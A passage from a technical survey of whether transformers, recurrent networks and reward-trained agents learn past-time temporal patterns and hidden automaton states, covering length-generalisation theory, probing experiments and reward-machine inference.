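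Huang and colleagues explained why transformers extend some simple patterns to longer traces and not others. Their theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner picks a transformer that is correct on all traces up to length n/2 and nearly as simple as possible. Simplicity depends on the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights.

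For large enough n, this learner is also correct on all traces up to length n, and the complexity of its transformers stays bounded as n grows, if and only if a single algorithm of a certain kind computes the pattern at every length. The algorithm may use position only to look at nearby steps or to follow a repeating cycle. In the proof, the bound on complexity leaves finitely many candidate algorithms. Each wrong candidate makes an error at some length, and the learner rejects it once the training traces are that long.

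Every pattern that the counting language C-RASP can express has such an algorithm, even if the C-RASP program also uses nearby or periodic positions. But Huang and colleagues proved that no such program computes ¬c S a. No such program computes the full release condition either, because adding "or the last event is an approval" to it would produce a program for ¬c S a. Parity also has no such program.

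They then returned to 17 regular languages from the 2020 benchmark, training on lengths up to 50 and testing on lengths up to 150. They had found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exist for the other four. Transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the other four, including the flip-flop. This explains the earlier puzzle, because even a simple two-state automaton can need a lookup that counting cannot replace.

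At first, researchers had to find a program for each language by hand or prove that none existed. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. The algorithm repeatedly factors counters out of the pattern until it leaves a simple remainder or can go no further. Its running time is polynomial in the number of different effects that words can have on the automaton's states, which can be much larger than the number of states. In the paper's experiments, this test predicted success better than the older classes did.

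C-RASP includes every language in LTL[P], and also (ad)* and "some a's, then equally many d's", on which Li and Cotterell's transformers failed. Differences between the experiments could explain this mismatch. Li and Cotterell had networks classify whole traces of up to 500 events, while Huang and colleagues had them predict which events may come next, in traces of up to 150 events. Prediction is easier for (ad)*, as the previous section explained. Under both theories, the release condition and parity are out of transformers' reach.

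Transformers do less well on much longer traces. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses traces with up to 64,000 state changes. Its easiest level corresponds to LTL[P], where a variable can be set only once. The next level corresponds to PLTL, where a variable can be overwritten, as u can. Transformers trained on these tasks failed to generalise even at the easiest level. Networks with recurrent layers generalised fully on both levels and on a third that includes parity. Membership in LTL[P] is therefore good evidence that a transformer will generalise to traces about ten times the training length, but not to traces of arbitrary length.

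The same paper tested language models that had not been trained specifically on these tasks. Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the first two levels, but on harder levels their accuracy fell as inputs got longer. Smaller open models already got noticeably worse at the second level. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that models with around 10 billion parameters could follow flip-flop instructions but made rare errors, more often on longer traces.

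### How many training traces are needed, and how long they should be

Transformers need a lot of data to learn to track states, even when the test traces are no longer than the training traces. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) found that the amount of data transformers need grows much faster with trace length and the number of states than the amount recurrent networks need. Recurrent networks reused what they had learned across lengths, while transformers learned largely separate solutions for different lengths, so training them on one length helped little with another and sometimes hurt performance.

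For patterns in LTL[P], Henry and colleagues proved bounds in October 2026 that combine the number of training traces, N, with their maximum length, K. Their proof compares the trained network with a reference network that always gives the right answer. Both have fixed precision, soft attention and no position information, so an automaton that never returns to a state it has left can detect whether they have disagreed. If this automaton can change state at most C times, and the two networks agree on every trace of up to C events, then they agree on all traces.

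In practice, a network trains on a random sample. Suppose there are s possible events, all equally likely. Until the automaton reaches a state it can no longer leave, each event has at least a 1/s chance of moving it on. Let q(K) be the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with success probability 1/s. Then, with high probability, the error rate on traces of any maximum length from K upwards is at most

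A / (N · q(K))

where A depends on the sizes of the two networks, the number format and the chance of failure one accepts.

This formula shows why a few long traces can work better than many short ones. If s = 3, C = 10 and K = 10, all ten trials have to succeed, so q is 1/59,049. If K is 30 instead, q is more than one half. Tripling the length therefore reduces the required number of traces by a factor of more than 29,000, and the total number of training events by a factor of nearly 10,000. Further increases in length reduce these numbers little, if at all, because q cannot exceed 1. Henry and colleagues' formula for a nearly optimal length gives 59 in this example.

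In one of their tasks, for example, the network must determine whether all 15 possible events have occurred. If events are equally likely, a trace of 15 events contains all of them about three times in a million, while a trace of 75 does so about 92% of the time. Short traces therefore give the network almost no positive examples to learn from.

Networks trained in the ordinary way and tested on traces five times as long as those in training showed the same trade-off. Patterns that required a larger reference network needed more and longer training traces, while the size of the trained network mattered little. The bounds are far too loose for a designer to work out how many traces to collect, because their constants depend on how many values the number format can represent. They also assume an idealised learner, such as one that draws random weights until they fit all the training data.

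An extension of the theorem covers local attention but not the release condition. The theorem does cover a version of the condition limited to k alternations of approvals and changes, and the required training length grows with k. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length for all of C-RASP, although it calls C-RASP the most predictive account available.

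### What a designer can infer before training

A designer can translate a new formula into its minimal automaton and apply the tests for LTL[P], LTL[P, Y] and C-RASP before training a network. The table gives the expectations for four patterns, assuming that a, c and d are the only events and that the network sees correct labels.

| Pattern | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| d ∧ Pa | should work on moderately longer traces | should work |
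| d ∧ Ya, the repaired rule | should work with a one-step local window | should work |
| d ∧ (¬c S a) | likely to fail on longer traces or unusual spacing | should work |
| even number of deployments | likely to fail on longer traces | should work |

These expectations apply to traces longer than those used in training. If no real trace will exceed 200 events, the designer can train on traces of that length, and a transformer may do well enough on the release condition. The flip-flop results show that the spacing of events still matters in that case. The automaton can label any trace without manual work, so the designer can generate some training traces with long runs of deployments after approvals and after changes, and others in which approvals and changes alternate quickly.

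The test traces need the same variety. For the release condition, reporting errors separately for each number of steps since the latest approval or change is more informative than reporting one average. If a network looks back only 20 steps, this breakdown will show errors starting just beyond that distance, even if overall accuracy is 99%.

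## Whether reward alone teaches an agent to track the pattern

An agent trained on reward gets no labelled traces, only a reward that reflects how well its own choices turned out. Allchin tested whether that reward is enough for the agent to track an automaton whose state it never sees.

### The hidden-automaton environment

In each task, a DFA reads a run of events. At each step, the agent chooses the event with probability one half, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every event, whether the current choice is its own, and how many steps remain. It earns 1 if the last event leaves the DFA in an accepting state, and 0 otherwise. In the parity task, for example, the events are 0 and 1, and the agent earns the reward if the run contains an even number of 1s.

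The main network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with about 63,000 parameters. A GRU is a recurrent network similar to an LSTM. A standard training run had about 384,000 episodes of 4 to 32 events each. Allchin repeated most experiments with five random seeds.

### A four-part audit

Because the automaton is known, Allchin can check each trained agent in four ways:

1. Calculate the best achievable return, and express the agent's return as a share of it.
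2. Train a probe to predict the automaton's state from the network's activations.
3. Edit the activations, and see whether the agent's action changes to match.
4. Train the same kind of network on state labels, to check that it can represent the state at all.

For the best return, let V(q, r) be the highest possible probability of success from state q with r steps left. With no steps left, V is 1 in accepting states and 0 in the others. For longer runs, we work backwards. If δ(q, e) is the state that event e leads to from q, then

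V(q, r) = ½ · maxₑ V(δ(q, e), r − 1) + ½ · averageₑ V(δ(q, e), r − 1)

The two halves cover the steps where the agent chooses and the steps where the environment does.

On parity, one event always leads to "even" and the other to "odd". With one step left, the agent always succeeds if it chooses the event, and succeeds half the time if it doesn't. V is therefore ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 0.75 in both states. With more steps left, every event leads to a state worth 0.75, so V stays at 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, which is 0.5/0.75 = 67% of the best return, so an agent that scores 67% on parity has learned nothing useful.

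On parity, only the last choice matters, but it has to agree with the running count to earn the best return. Some other rewards don't require any tracking. Allchin did not test the release condition, but we can apply the same calculation to it, with a, c and d as the events. An optimal policy chooses an approval at every opportunity before the last step, and a deployment at the last step. In a long run, the last event is then a deployment with probability 2/3, and an approval still stands with probability 4/5, so the agent succeeds about 53% of the time. To follow this policy, the agent only needs to know when it has reached the last step. If the designer also penalised unapproved deployments, the best last choice would depend on whether the approval still stood, so the agent would have to track that too.

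The probe is a linear classifier. Its accuracy means little by itself, because a classifier that always names the most common state may already do well. Allchin therefore calculates

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

where "majority" is the accuracy of always naming the most common state. If that baseline is 54% and the probe is correct 77% of the time, recovery is 0.23/0.46 = 0.5. Some results below give only the probe's gain, which is its accuracy minus the baseline.

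Probing an agent on its own runs can overstate how well it tracks the pattern. Suppose an agent makes the count even whenever it gets to choose. It then needs to remember only the events since its last choice, and its memory may be wrong on traces that another policy produces. For this reason, Allchin also ran the trained networks on random events. On the counter modulo 5, recovery fell from 0.48 to 0.26.

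A successful probe shows that the activations contain the state, but the agent may not use it. For the third check, Allchin shifts the activations in the direction the probe associates with a different state. If the agent uses that information, its preferred action should change to the one that suits the new state. Allchin compares the result with that of an equally large shift in a random direction.

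The supervised check rules out a weak network as the explanation. A GRU trained on state labels predicted the state perfectly, even on traces four times as long as those in training. A transformer reached only 54% on long parity traces, close to chance. Labels at every step give far more feedback than one reward per episode, so the check shows that the GRU can represent the state but is only weak evidence of how easily it could learn to do so from reward.

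### The effect of the training method

Allchin compared two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. A2C (advantage actor-critic) makes choices more likely if they led to better results than expected. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) does the same, but learns several times from each batch of episodes and limits how far each update can change the policy. Allchin tested each algorithm with two ways of assigning credit. "Broadcast" credits every choice with the full final reward, while "discounted" gives earlier choices less credit.

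The tasks were parity and mod 3. In mod k, the events are the digits of a binary number, and the agent earns the reward if that number is divisible by k. The automaton only has to store the remainder.

| Training | Parity: share of best return | Parity: probe gain | Mod 3: share of best return | Mod 3: probe gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random play | 67% | – | 48% | – |
| A2C, broadcast | 66% | 0.01 | 51% | 0.02 |
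| A2C, discounted | 65% | 0.02 | 66% | 0.15 |
| PPO, broadcast | 79% | 0.13 | 96% | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 80% | 0.20 | 80% | 0.21 |

Before running PPO, Allchin wrote down two possible explanations for A2C's failure, that the algorithm was weak or that the reward was uninformative, and a rule for deciding between them. The results favoured the first explanation. With the credit scheme held fixed, switching from A2C to PPO raised the probe gain by between 0.06 and 0.32. Switching to discounted credit raised it by at most 0.13, and lowered it by 0.13 for PPO on mod 3. Results varied widely between seeds, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

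Longer training helped on only one of the tasks. With five times as much training, A2C reached 95% of the best return on mod 3, and its probe gain rose to 0.34. On parity it stayed at the level of random play, with a probe gain of 0.02.

Potential-based shaping succeeded on both tasks. Allchin used V as the potential, so the reward after every event reflected whether the agent's chances had improved. Probe gains reached 0.30 on parity and 0.35 on mod 3, close to the 0.28 and 0.36 that Allchin obtained by adding a training loss for predicting the true state. Both methods need the automaton, so they serve here only as reference points.

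PPO did worse on larger counters, although a GRU trained on labels represented all of them perfectly. The last column of the table shows PPO's probe gain divided by the probe gain from training with the extra loss on the true state.

| k | PPO's share of best return | Probe gain | Fraction of the reference gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 94% | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 72% | 0.24 | 0.52 |
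| 7 | 65% | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 75% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 46% | 0.19 | 0.31 |

The decline is uneven, but the difference between the smallest and largest counters is clear. Although the mod 2 and parity automata both have two states, PPO does better on mod 2 because the last digit alone determines whether a binary number is even. On mod 11, the extra loss raised the agent's return by 43 points, so the missing state information had been substantially lowering its return.

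### A missing state and poor control

An agent can earn little reward because it keeps no record of the pattern, which Allchin calls a perception gap, or because it keeps an accurate record but uses it poorly, which Allchin calls a planning gap. For example, two release agents penalized for unapproved deployments may earn the same low return, even though one keeps no record of whether an approval is still in effect and the other keeps an accurate record but deploys at the wrong times.

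Both occurred in the experiments. In the task where the run has to end with 1000, the probe gain was 0.62, yet the agent earned only 41% of the best return. In the barcode task, the agent fell 82 percentage points short of the best return and the probe gain was only 0.03. Among the nine tasks where the shortfall was at least 25 points, probe gains ranged from 0.03 to 0.65. Across all tasks, the rank correlation between the shortfall and the probe gain was only −0.29. The drop in return on longer runs predicted the probe gain no better, with a correlation of −0.25.

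A designer therefore cannot tell from return alone whether an agent lacks the state and needs better memory or more informative training, or has the state and needs to learn better decisions. Allchin notes that these remedies can overlap, since better representations can improve decisions and better decisions can improve representations.

Editing the activations gave mixed evidence that agents with a decodable state use it. In a task where the run has to end with 101, meaningful shifts produced the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the seed, compared with 4% to 7% for random shifts. Three of the five agents responded more to the meaningful shift than to a random one, and two did not. The edits worked more reliably in seven agents trained with an extra prediction loss, producing the predicted action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random shifts.

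### Permutation automata as a warning sign

Parity and mod 3 are permutation automata, in which no event leads from two different states to the same state. Mod 2 is not a permutation automaton, because each new digit overwrites the last. A designer can check the transition table for this property before training.

On 15 tasks that Allchin had designed or extracted from real systems, this property separated hard tasks from easy ones perfectly when combined with a measure of control. The measure compares the best return with random play and with an agent that chooses every event:

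L = (V_best − V_random) / (V_full − V_random)

For parity, L is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. A rule that fits the tasks it came from may fail on others, so Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and two or three events. In 103, each event rearranges the states at random. In the other 50, every transition leads to a random state. Allchin kept only automata on which skilled play clearly beats random play, and used PPO to train five GRU agents on each.

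| Automata | Number | State missing | State present, poor control | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

"State missing" means an average recovery below 0.5, and "solved" means recovery of at least 0.5 and at least 85% of the best return. The state was missing for 83% of the permutation automata and 40% of the others. The measure L did not carry over to the new automata. The state was missing for 30 of the 38 permutation automata rated easy by L.

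The difference between the groups held up when the probing method changed. A nonlinear probe found the state in only three of the 106 failed cases. When Allchin ran the networks on random events, the linear probe failed to find the state for 93 of the 103 permutation automata, up from 86, and for 19 of the other 50, down from 20. With recovery thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, the failure rate for permutation automata stayed between 75% and 87%. Allchin also merged states that call for the same actions and have the same value at every remaining length, in case agents were being counted as failures for ignoring irrelevant distinctions, but this changed no classifications.

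Most of the agents that did not represent the state also earned low returns. Their median return was 48% of the best, and only two of the 106 reached 85%. An agent can earn a high reward without representing the state, as the clock policy for the release condition shows, but this was rare on these random automata.

Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata, though those with a low L make up only about 1% of suitable random automata, so the percentages are not estimates for patterns in general. The automata are small, and most of the evidence comes from one architecture, although an LSTM gave similar results on the 33 automata where Allchin tried it. The study has a single author, who has released the code and all 153 automata so that others can repeat the experiments.

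### What this implies for PLTL patterns

The state was missing for 86 of the 103 permutation automata. PLTL cannot define the pattern of any non-trivial permutation automaton, so a designer who writes a PLTL formula will not encounter these automata. This is an advantage of past formulas, but it does not mean that reward teaches PLTL patterns reliably.

The 50 other automata are not a sample of PLTL patterns either. PLTL requires an automaton without counters, and random transitions often create them. For a single event with random transitions on n states, the probability that repeating it never leads through a cycle of two or more states is (n + 1)ⁿ⁻¹/nⁿ, which is 59% for three states and 32% for seven. With two events, neither creates such a cycle in about 35% of three-state automata and 10% of seven-state ones, and longer words can create further counters. This rough estimate ignores Allchin's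 selection of suitable tasks and the few states that don't affect the language. It suggests that PLTL can define only a minority of the 50, so the failure rate for PLTL patterns could be higher or lower than 40%.

The hand-designed tasks are more direct evidence, though there are few of them. "The run ends with 101" and "the run never contains three 0s in a row" both have simple PLTL formulas. PPO also solved a task that required the agent to obtain a credential and later submit it. The credential resembles the approval bit, except that nothing cancels it. On the patterns that depend on the last three or four events, the agents had the state but failed at control.

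The automata from real systems divide in the same way. PPO earned 65% of the best return on the check for divisibility by seven, with a probe gain of 0.30. It learned almost nothing about the state on the barcode check. The supervised GRU also failed on the barcode check with 10,000 training samples but was perfect with 104,000, so it had failed because of too little data, not because of the network. PPO learned all seven process-log automata, which PLTL can define.

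### Why early choices may get too little credit

Allchin proposes that random events hide the effect of early choices. Suppose the agent chooses 1 early in a parity run. If the environment later picks an event at random, "even" and "odd" become equally likely, so the average final reward is the same as if the agent had chosen 0. The choice still affects the state, though, because in a permutation automaton the same later events always take two different states to two different states.

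The formal argument has three steps:

1. The average learning signal for a choice is at most proportional to the difference it makes to the probability of success.
2. In a permutation automaton, each random event shrinks the differences between states by a factor σ or more.
3. If the agent's later choices do not respond to what happens, they cannot increase those differences.

Let p be the probability that the agent controls a step, n the number of states, and s the number of steps after the choice. The average signal under broadcast credit is then at most

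B · √n · (p + (1 − p)σ)ˢ

where B limits the size of the gradient for a single choice. For parity, σ is 0, so with p = ½ the last factor is ½ˢ, or about one in a million for s = 20. For mod 5, σ is about 0.81 and the factor is about 0.14.

The argument requires σ to be below 1, and its third step fits an untrained agent better than a trained one. The bound need not hold for an agent that responds to events. For example, if the environment picks a 1, the agent can later choose another 1 to cancel it. Allchin therefore presents the argument as a possible explanation for failure, not as a proof that learning must fail.

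On parity, an early choice makes no difference even under the best policy, so the agent loses nothing if that choice gets no credit. The agent needs to learn to make the last choice correctly, and that choice gets full credit for the reward. The hard part may be discovering from a single final reward that the right choice depends on all the earlier events together.

Loss of credit also occurs in automata whose state stops depending on early events. If each step is an approval, change or deployment chosen uniformly at random, a standing approval still affects the state after s steps only if all s are deployments, which has probability (1/3)ˢ. But after a new approval or change, the old approval no longer affects the state, so the agent can safely forget it. Loss of credit also doesn't explain most of the 20 failures among the non-permutation automata, where early events continued to affect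 the outcome. Allchin found no structural property that predicted those failures.

### Observations that reveal part of the state

Sparse reward is less of an obstacle if the observations carry information about the state. Allchin added a symbol to each step that identified the automaton's current state with probability β and was otherwise random. Allchin also added a training loss for predicting this symbol before the network saw it. This loss needs no state labels.

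| Version of mod 5 | Share of best return | Probe gain |
|---|---|---|
| original task | 50% | 0.17 |
| β = 0, with the prediction loss | 50% | 0.14 |
| β = 0.1, without the prediction loss | 90% | 0.38 |
| β = 0.1, with the prediction loss | 93% | 0.47 |
| an extra action that leaves the state unchanged | 89% | 0.27 |

Most of the improvement came from the observations, even though only one symbol in ten was informative. The prediction loss mattered more on runs of 65 to 128 events, where it raised the return from 61% to 80%. Training the network to predict the ordinary events instead did not help on parity or mod 3 and sometimes lowered the return.

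The extra action in the last row lets the agent keep the automaton in an accepting state when it can choose. The automaton is still a permutation automaton, so its structure does not determine how hard the task is.

### A preliminary test on language models

Allchin also adapted the environment for Qwen2.5, a family of open language models from 2024. The model read a log of tool calls with arbitrary event names and picked one action at a time. Allchin did not let it write out intermediate reasoning, because it could then have kept the state in the text instead of in its activations.

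These models already held part of the state before training on the task. A probe on the 3-billion-parameter model scored 61% on mod 5 with eight events, where chance was 20%, but was close to chance with 24 events. Fine-tuning the models to predict the state did not prevent this drop. On mod 3, 5 and 7, recovery fell from 0.48–0.62 at eight events to 0.13–0.25 at 24, where models with 14 billion parameters did no better than those with 1.5 billion.

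PPO improved the 3-billion-parameter model on a simple workflow but not on mod 5. In a version of mod 7 where the agent chose 80% of the events, five of six runs briefly reached about the best possible return. Four of them then fell to 13% of the best possible return, below the 18% from random play, and the fifth returned to its earlier plateau. In one of the collapsed runs, the probe was still 78% accurate, compared with at most 20% by chance, so the model still represented the state but acted poorly. No model earned a high return without representing the state, but these models start with much of the state already represented, so the test was very unlikely to produce such a case.

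Results can differ when a model can write down its steps. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) first trained models to predict the text of parity examples, some of which included intermediate steps. When those steps were too rare for the models to learn parity from prediction alone, switching to reinforcement learning required far fewer samples than continuing with prediction.

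### Evidence from other reward-trained agents

Reward can teach an agent to remember a single cue for a long time. In a T-maze, a sign at the start of a corridor shows which way to turn at the end. The reward for turning up at the junction has the form "turn up ∧ O(sign points up)", which needs no "since". *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) trains recurrent networks on this task with Q-learning and measures how much information their activations contain about the true state. With a 50-step corridor, the correlation between this information and the return was 0.82, and no network with less than five bits earned the maximum return.

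The measure covers the agent's position as well as the sign, and the sign accounts for only one of the about 6.7 bits. The researchers also made exploration easier by having random moves favour walking down the corridor. When they added variables irrelevant to the reward, information about them faded during training. This agrees with the calculation for the release condition, where the reward would give an agent no incentive to keep the approval bit.

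An explicit memory makes it easier to see what an agent has learned to keep. In *Beyond Sliding Windows*, Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues (2025) gave agents a few memory slots and let them choose which observation to discard at each step. In the T-maze, two slots, one for the sign and one for the current observation, were enough for corridors of any length. A memory that held only the most recent observations would have to be as long as the corridor. An agent could store the approval bit in the same way, by keeping the latest approval or change and discarding deployments.

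An agent's architecture affects how accurately a linear probe can identify the object the agent has to remember. In *CORA* (2026), the probe was 98.8% accurate on the paper's own memory design and 80.2% accurate on Mamba, a state-space model.

Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs*, obtained better results than Allchin on parity. Their agent read a string without influencing the events in it, then earned a reward for correctly accepting or rejecting it. After training with a form of Q-learning, the activations of an LSTM and a linear recurrent network formed separate clusters for the automaton's states. A transformer's activations mostly reflected the current symbol, and it earned less reward. The evidence for the clusters is visual and comes from strings of length 25, but it suggests that a final reward can teach a recurrent network to track parity.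 Allchin's failures must therefore depend partly on the algorithm, the amount of training or the need to influence events.

In many physical control tasks, each observation reveals part of the state. In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) used PPO to train six kinds of recurrent network, on reward alone, to stabilise an oscillating system from partial measurements. Linear probes of the networks explained 81% to 96% of the variation in the system's true state. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) similarly found that networks trained to estimate future reward formed representations resembling optimal estimates of the hidden state. Both results fit Allchin's finding that even occasional information about the state helps a great deal.

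Reward-trained agents can learn to plan ahead as well as to record the past. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans for future moves in the activations of an agent that solves Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. By editing the activations, they confirmed that these plans influence what the agent does.

A probe can also recover a state that the network did not learn through training. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) recovered the ideal summary of the history even from untrained recurrent networks, because these keep a jumbled record of past inputs that a flexible decoder can interpret. The paper therefore also tested the reverse, whether the ideal summary determines the network's activations. Agents trained only on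 reward generally did poorly on that test, even on tasks where they earned nearly the best return. Their activations contained the necessary information along with much that was irrelevant.

In Allchin's cases of poor control, a high probe score on "ends with 101" need not mean that reward taught the agent anything, because an untrained GRU may already retain the last three or four events. This concern doesn't apply to parity and mod 3, where the probes stayed near chance after weak training.

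An agent that has to succeed at many different goals is less able to do so without learning the state. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of goals has learned an accurate model of its environment, and that the model can be extracted from its policy. Allchin's agents each had a single goal, so the theorem does not apply to them.

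## Helping an agent learn the pattern when its automaton is not supplied

A designer who has a formula and can detect its events should give the agent the memory bits. This may be impossible because the reward comes from people who never wrote down their rule, the agent sees only images, or the automaton is too large to build. Researchers have tried three approaches: training a network to predict success, inferring an automaton from traces and rewards, and building a trainable automaton into the network.

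### Predicting eventual success

Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, train two networks. The predictor reads the whole history and estimates the probability that the agent will satisfy the specification at some later step. The actor chooses the next action. It receives the current state and the predictor's features, which are the numbers in the predictor's second-to-last layer. Training repeats four steps:

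1. Run the current actor and collect a batch of complete runs with their rewards.
2. Pick random steps in these runs. Label the history up to each step 1 if the agent satisfied the specification later in that run, and 0 otherwise.
3. Update the actor with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which makes the actions in a run more likely if the run did better than the batch average.
4. Update the predictor to reduce its errors on the labels.

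In step 3, the method replaces each run's reward R with e^(10R). Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, about 22,000 and about 485 million, so a rare run with a reward of 2 dominates the update. The designer needs a program that can check a finished run, but doesn't need an automaton.

The method relies on the features revealing the automaton's state. Suppose the predictor's error is at most ε and, for each environment state, the true chances of success from any two automaton states differ by more than 4ε. Two histories that lead to the same automaton state have the same true chance, so their predictions differ by at most 2ε. If they lead to different automaton states, their predictions differ by more than 4ε − 2ε = 2ε. For example, with ε = 0.01 and true chances of 0.50 and 0.55, the predictions lie between 0.49 and 0.51 for one state and between 0.54 and 0.56 for the other.

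An actor that reads the features can therefore do as well as any policy that reads the full history. The proof does not show that training finds such an actor.

The assumption that different states have different chances of success can fail even in simple tasks. In the T-maze described earlier, an agent that turns at random succeeds half the time, whether the sign pointed up or down. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 is then as accurate as possible, so training does not favour storing the sign's direction. If the agent instead chooses the upper arm 60% of the time, its chance of success is 0.6 when the sign pointed up and 0.4 when it pointed down, and the predictor can learn the difference. But once the agent always succeeds, both chances are 1 and the predictor again has no difference to learn. The features may still contain the sign's direction, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

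The release condition has a similar problem in long runs. Suppose a, c and d are equally likely at every step. With ten steps left, the chance of at least one more approved deployment is 81% if u is on and 70% if it is off. With 30 steps left, the chances are 98.8% and 98.0%, so the theorem would apply only if the prediction error were below 0.2 percentage points. A better target would be whether the next deployment will earn a reward. In a long run, the chance that it will is 2/3 if u is on and 1/3 if it is off.

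### How well Actor-Predictor worked

In the main robot experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to keep visiting two landmarks, go to a third whenever it had visited a fourth, and avoid a fifth landmark and another robot. Actor-Predictor earned an average reward of 0.091. CyclER, the method of Shah and colleagues that rewards partial progress, earned 0.072, and LCER, which reuses experience across automaton states, earned 0.057. CyclER and LCER both received the automaton's state. Actor-Predictor learned more slowly than either because it had neither that state nor rewards for partial progress.

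The second experiment used a pattern that no finite automaton can recognise. On a 10 × 10 grid, the agent had to complete one errand n times and then a different one n times, and its reward was n. Four of five training runs reached n = 9, while the fifth stayed at the trivial solution, n = 1. CyclER reached n = 2, using an automaton with 137 states that could count only up to 15. The episodes lasted 400 steps, so the experiment does not show that the network can count without limit.

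Brozovich and colleagues also compared three kinds of predictor. The table gives average rewards, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Predictor | Robot visiting landmarks in order | Equal numbers of errands |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.0464 (0.0005) | 7.37 (3.56) |
| LSTM | 0.0458 (0.0038) | 0.20 (0.44) |
| transformer | 0.0373 (0.0209) | 0.17 (0.02) |

On the errands task, the LSTM and the transformer scored below 1, which the trivial solution earns, so they failed before they needed to count to large numbers. Mamba also needed the e^(10R) weighting on this task, since a version with e^R never got beyond n = 1.

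A linear probe recovered the automaton's state from the predictor with 99.6% accuracy on each of two robot tasks and 94.1% accuracy (standard deviation 10.3 points) on the errands task. These results support the theory, but the paper gives no majority baseline or result for an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the state the predictor learned through training.

The features were also useful for a related task. Brozovich and colleagues froze a predictor trained on one robot task, then trained a new actor on another task that added a second robot to avoid. The reward was 0.098, compared with 0.108 when they trained both networks from scratch.

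### Inferring a reward machine from contradictions

An automaton-learning algorithm separates histories by the rewards that can follow them. In the release task, the continuation d distinguishes the history a from the history c, because the agent earns a reward after a, d but not after c, d. No continuation distinguishes a from a, d, so the algorithm can treat them as the same state.

In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) start with a guessed reward machine and train the agent as if it were correct. When the rewards in an episode contradict the guess, their program stores the episode. A logic solver then finds the smallest machine consistent with all stored episodes.

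Suppose the first guess for the release task is a machine that never gives a reward. The episode a, d earns 1, which contradicts this guess, and the smallest replacement has one state and rewards every deployment. The episode c, d then earns 0, so the next machine needs two states to reward one deployment and not the other. These two episodes do not show how a code change after an approval affects the reward. The episode a, c, d would, but an agent that always deploys directly after an approval never produces it, so its machine may be wrong without any reward contradicting it.

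*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes the same danger. An agent may collect successful traces along only one path and miss the incomplete and failed traces that reveal other states. The paper's method therefore adds traces generated from an existing reward machine when one is available.

Xu and colleagues proved that their algorithm almost surely converges to an optimal policy if the solver always finds a smallest machine and the episodes are long enough. Their bound on the necessary length can grow exponentially with the number of environment states. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, explain why a much smaller bound is enough. A shortest episode on which the guessed and true machines disagree never repeats a combination of environment state, guessed-machine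 state and true-machine state before its last event, because cutting out the events between the repeats would give a shorter episode on which they disagree. Its length is therefore at most the product of the three numbers of states. With three environment states and two machines of two states each, 12 events are enough.

Finding the smallest machine is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large problem. On small tasks, the approach can greatly reduce the experience an agent needs. In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, a simulated car had to follow right-of-way rules that depended on which road it was on. Their agent learned the best policy within 100,000 steps, while ordinary Q-learning and a hierarchical method earned almost no reward in two million steps.

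Permutation automata are not especially hard for this approach. In the parity task, the runs 0 and 11 succeed, and the runs 1 and 10 fail. No one-state automaton fits these outcomes, and only the correct two-state automaton does. The same pattern was hard for Allchin's agents because their runs were much longer and they did not search for a small automaton.

### Choosing which traces to try

The L* algorithm can learn an automaton exactly by asking a teacher whether a given trace earns the reward and whether a proposed automaton is correct. In an experiment by Gaon and Brafman, the agent acted as the teacher. It tried to produce each requested trace and tested each proposed automaton by exploring until a reward contradicted the automaton. They proved that this method converges to an optimal policy in the limit.

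L* worked well when the rewarded patterns were short sequences of actions that the agent could perform at will. It failed in a grid world where moves often went wrong and a robot earned a reward for picking fruit after cleaning all the stains. The agent rarely produced the requested traces, and after a fixed number of attempts, the program recorded them as unrewarded. A different algorithm, which merges states in a tree of recorded traces, came close to the best policy after about 8 million steps, while learning with the correct automaton supplied took about 2 million.

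In *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020), the questions were easier to answer because the agent could restart at any time and knew the environment's transition probabilities, so it could plan how to produce a trace. It learned the correct reward machine in every trial of a small treasure-hunting task, taking about eight minutes each time.

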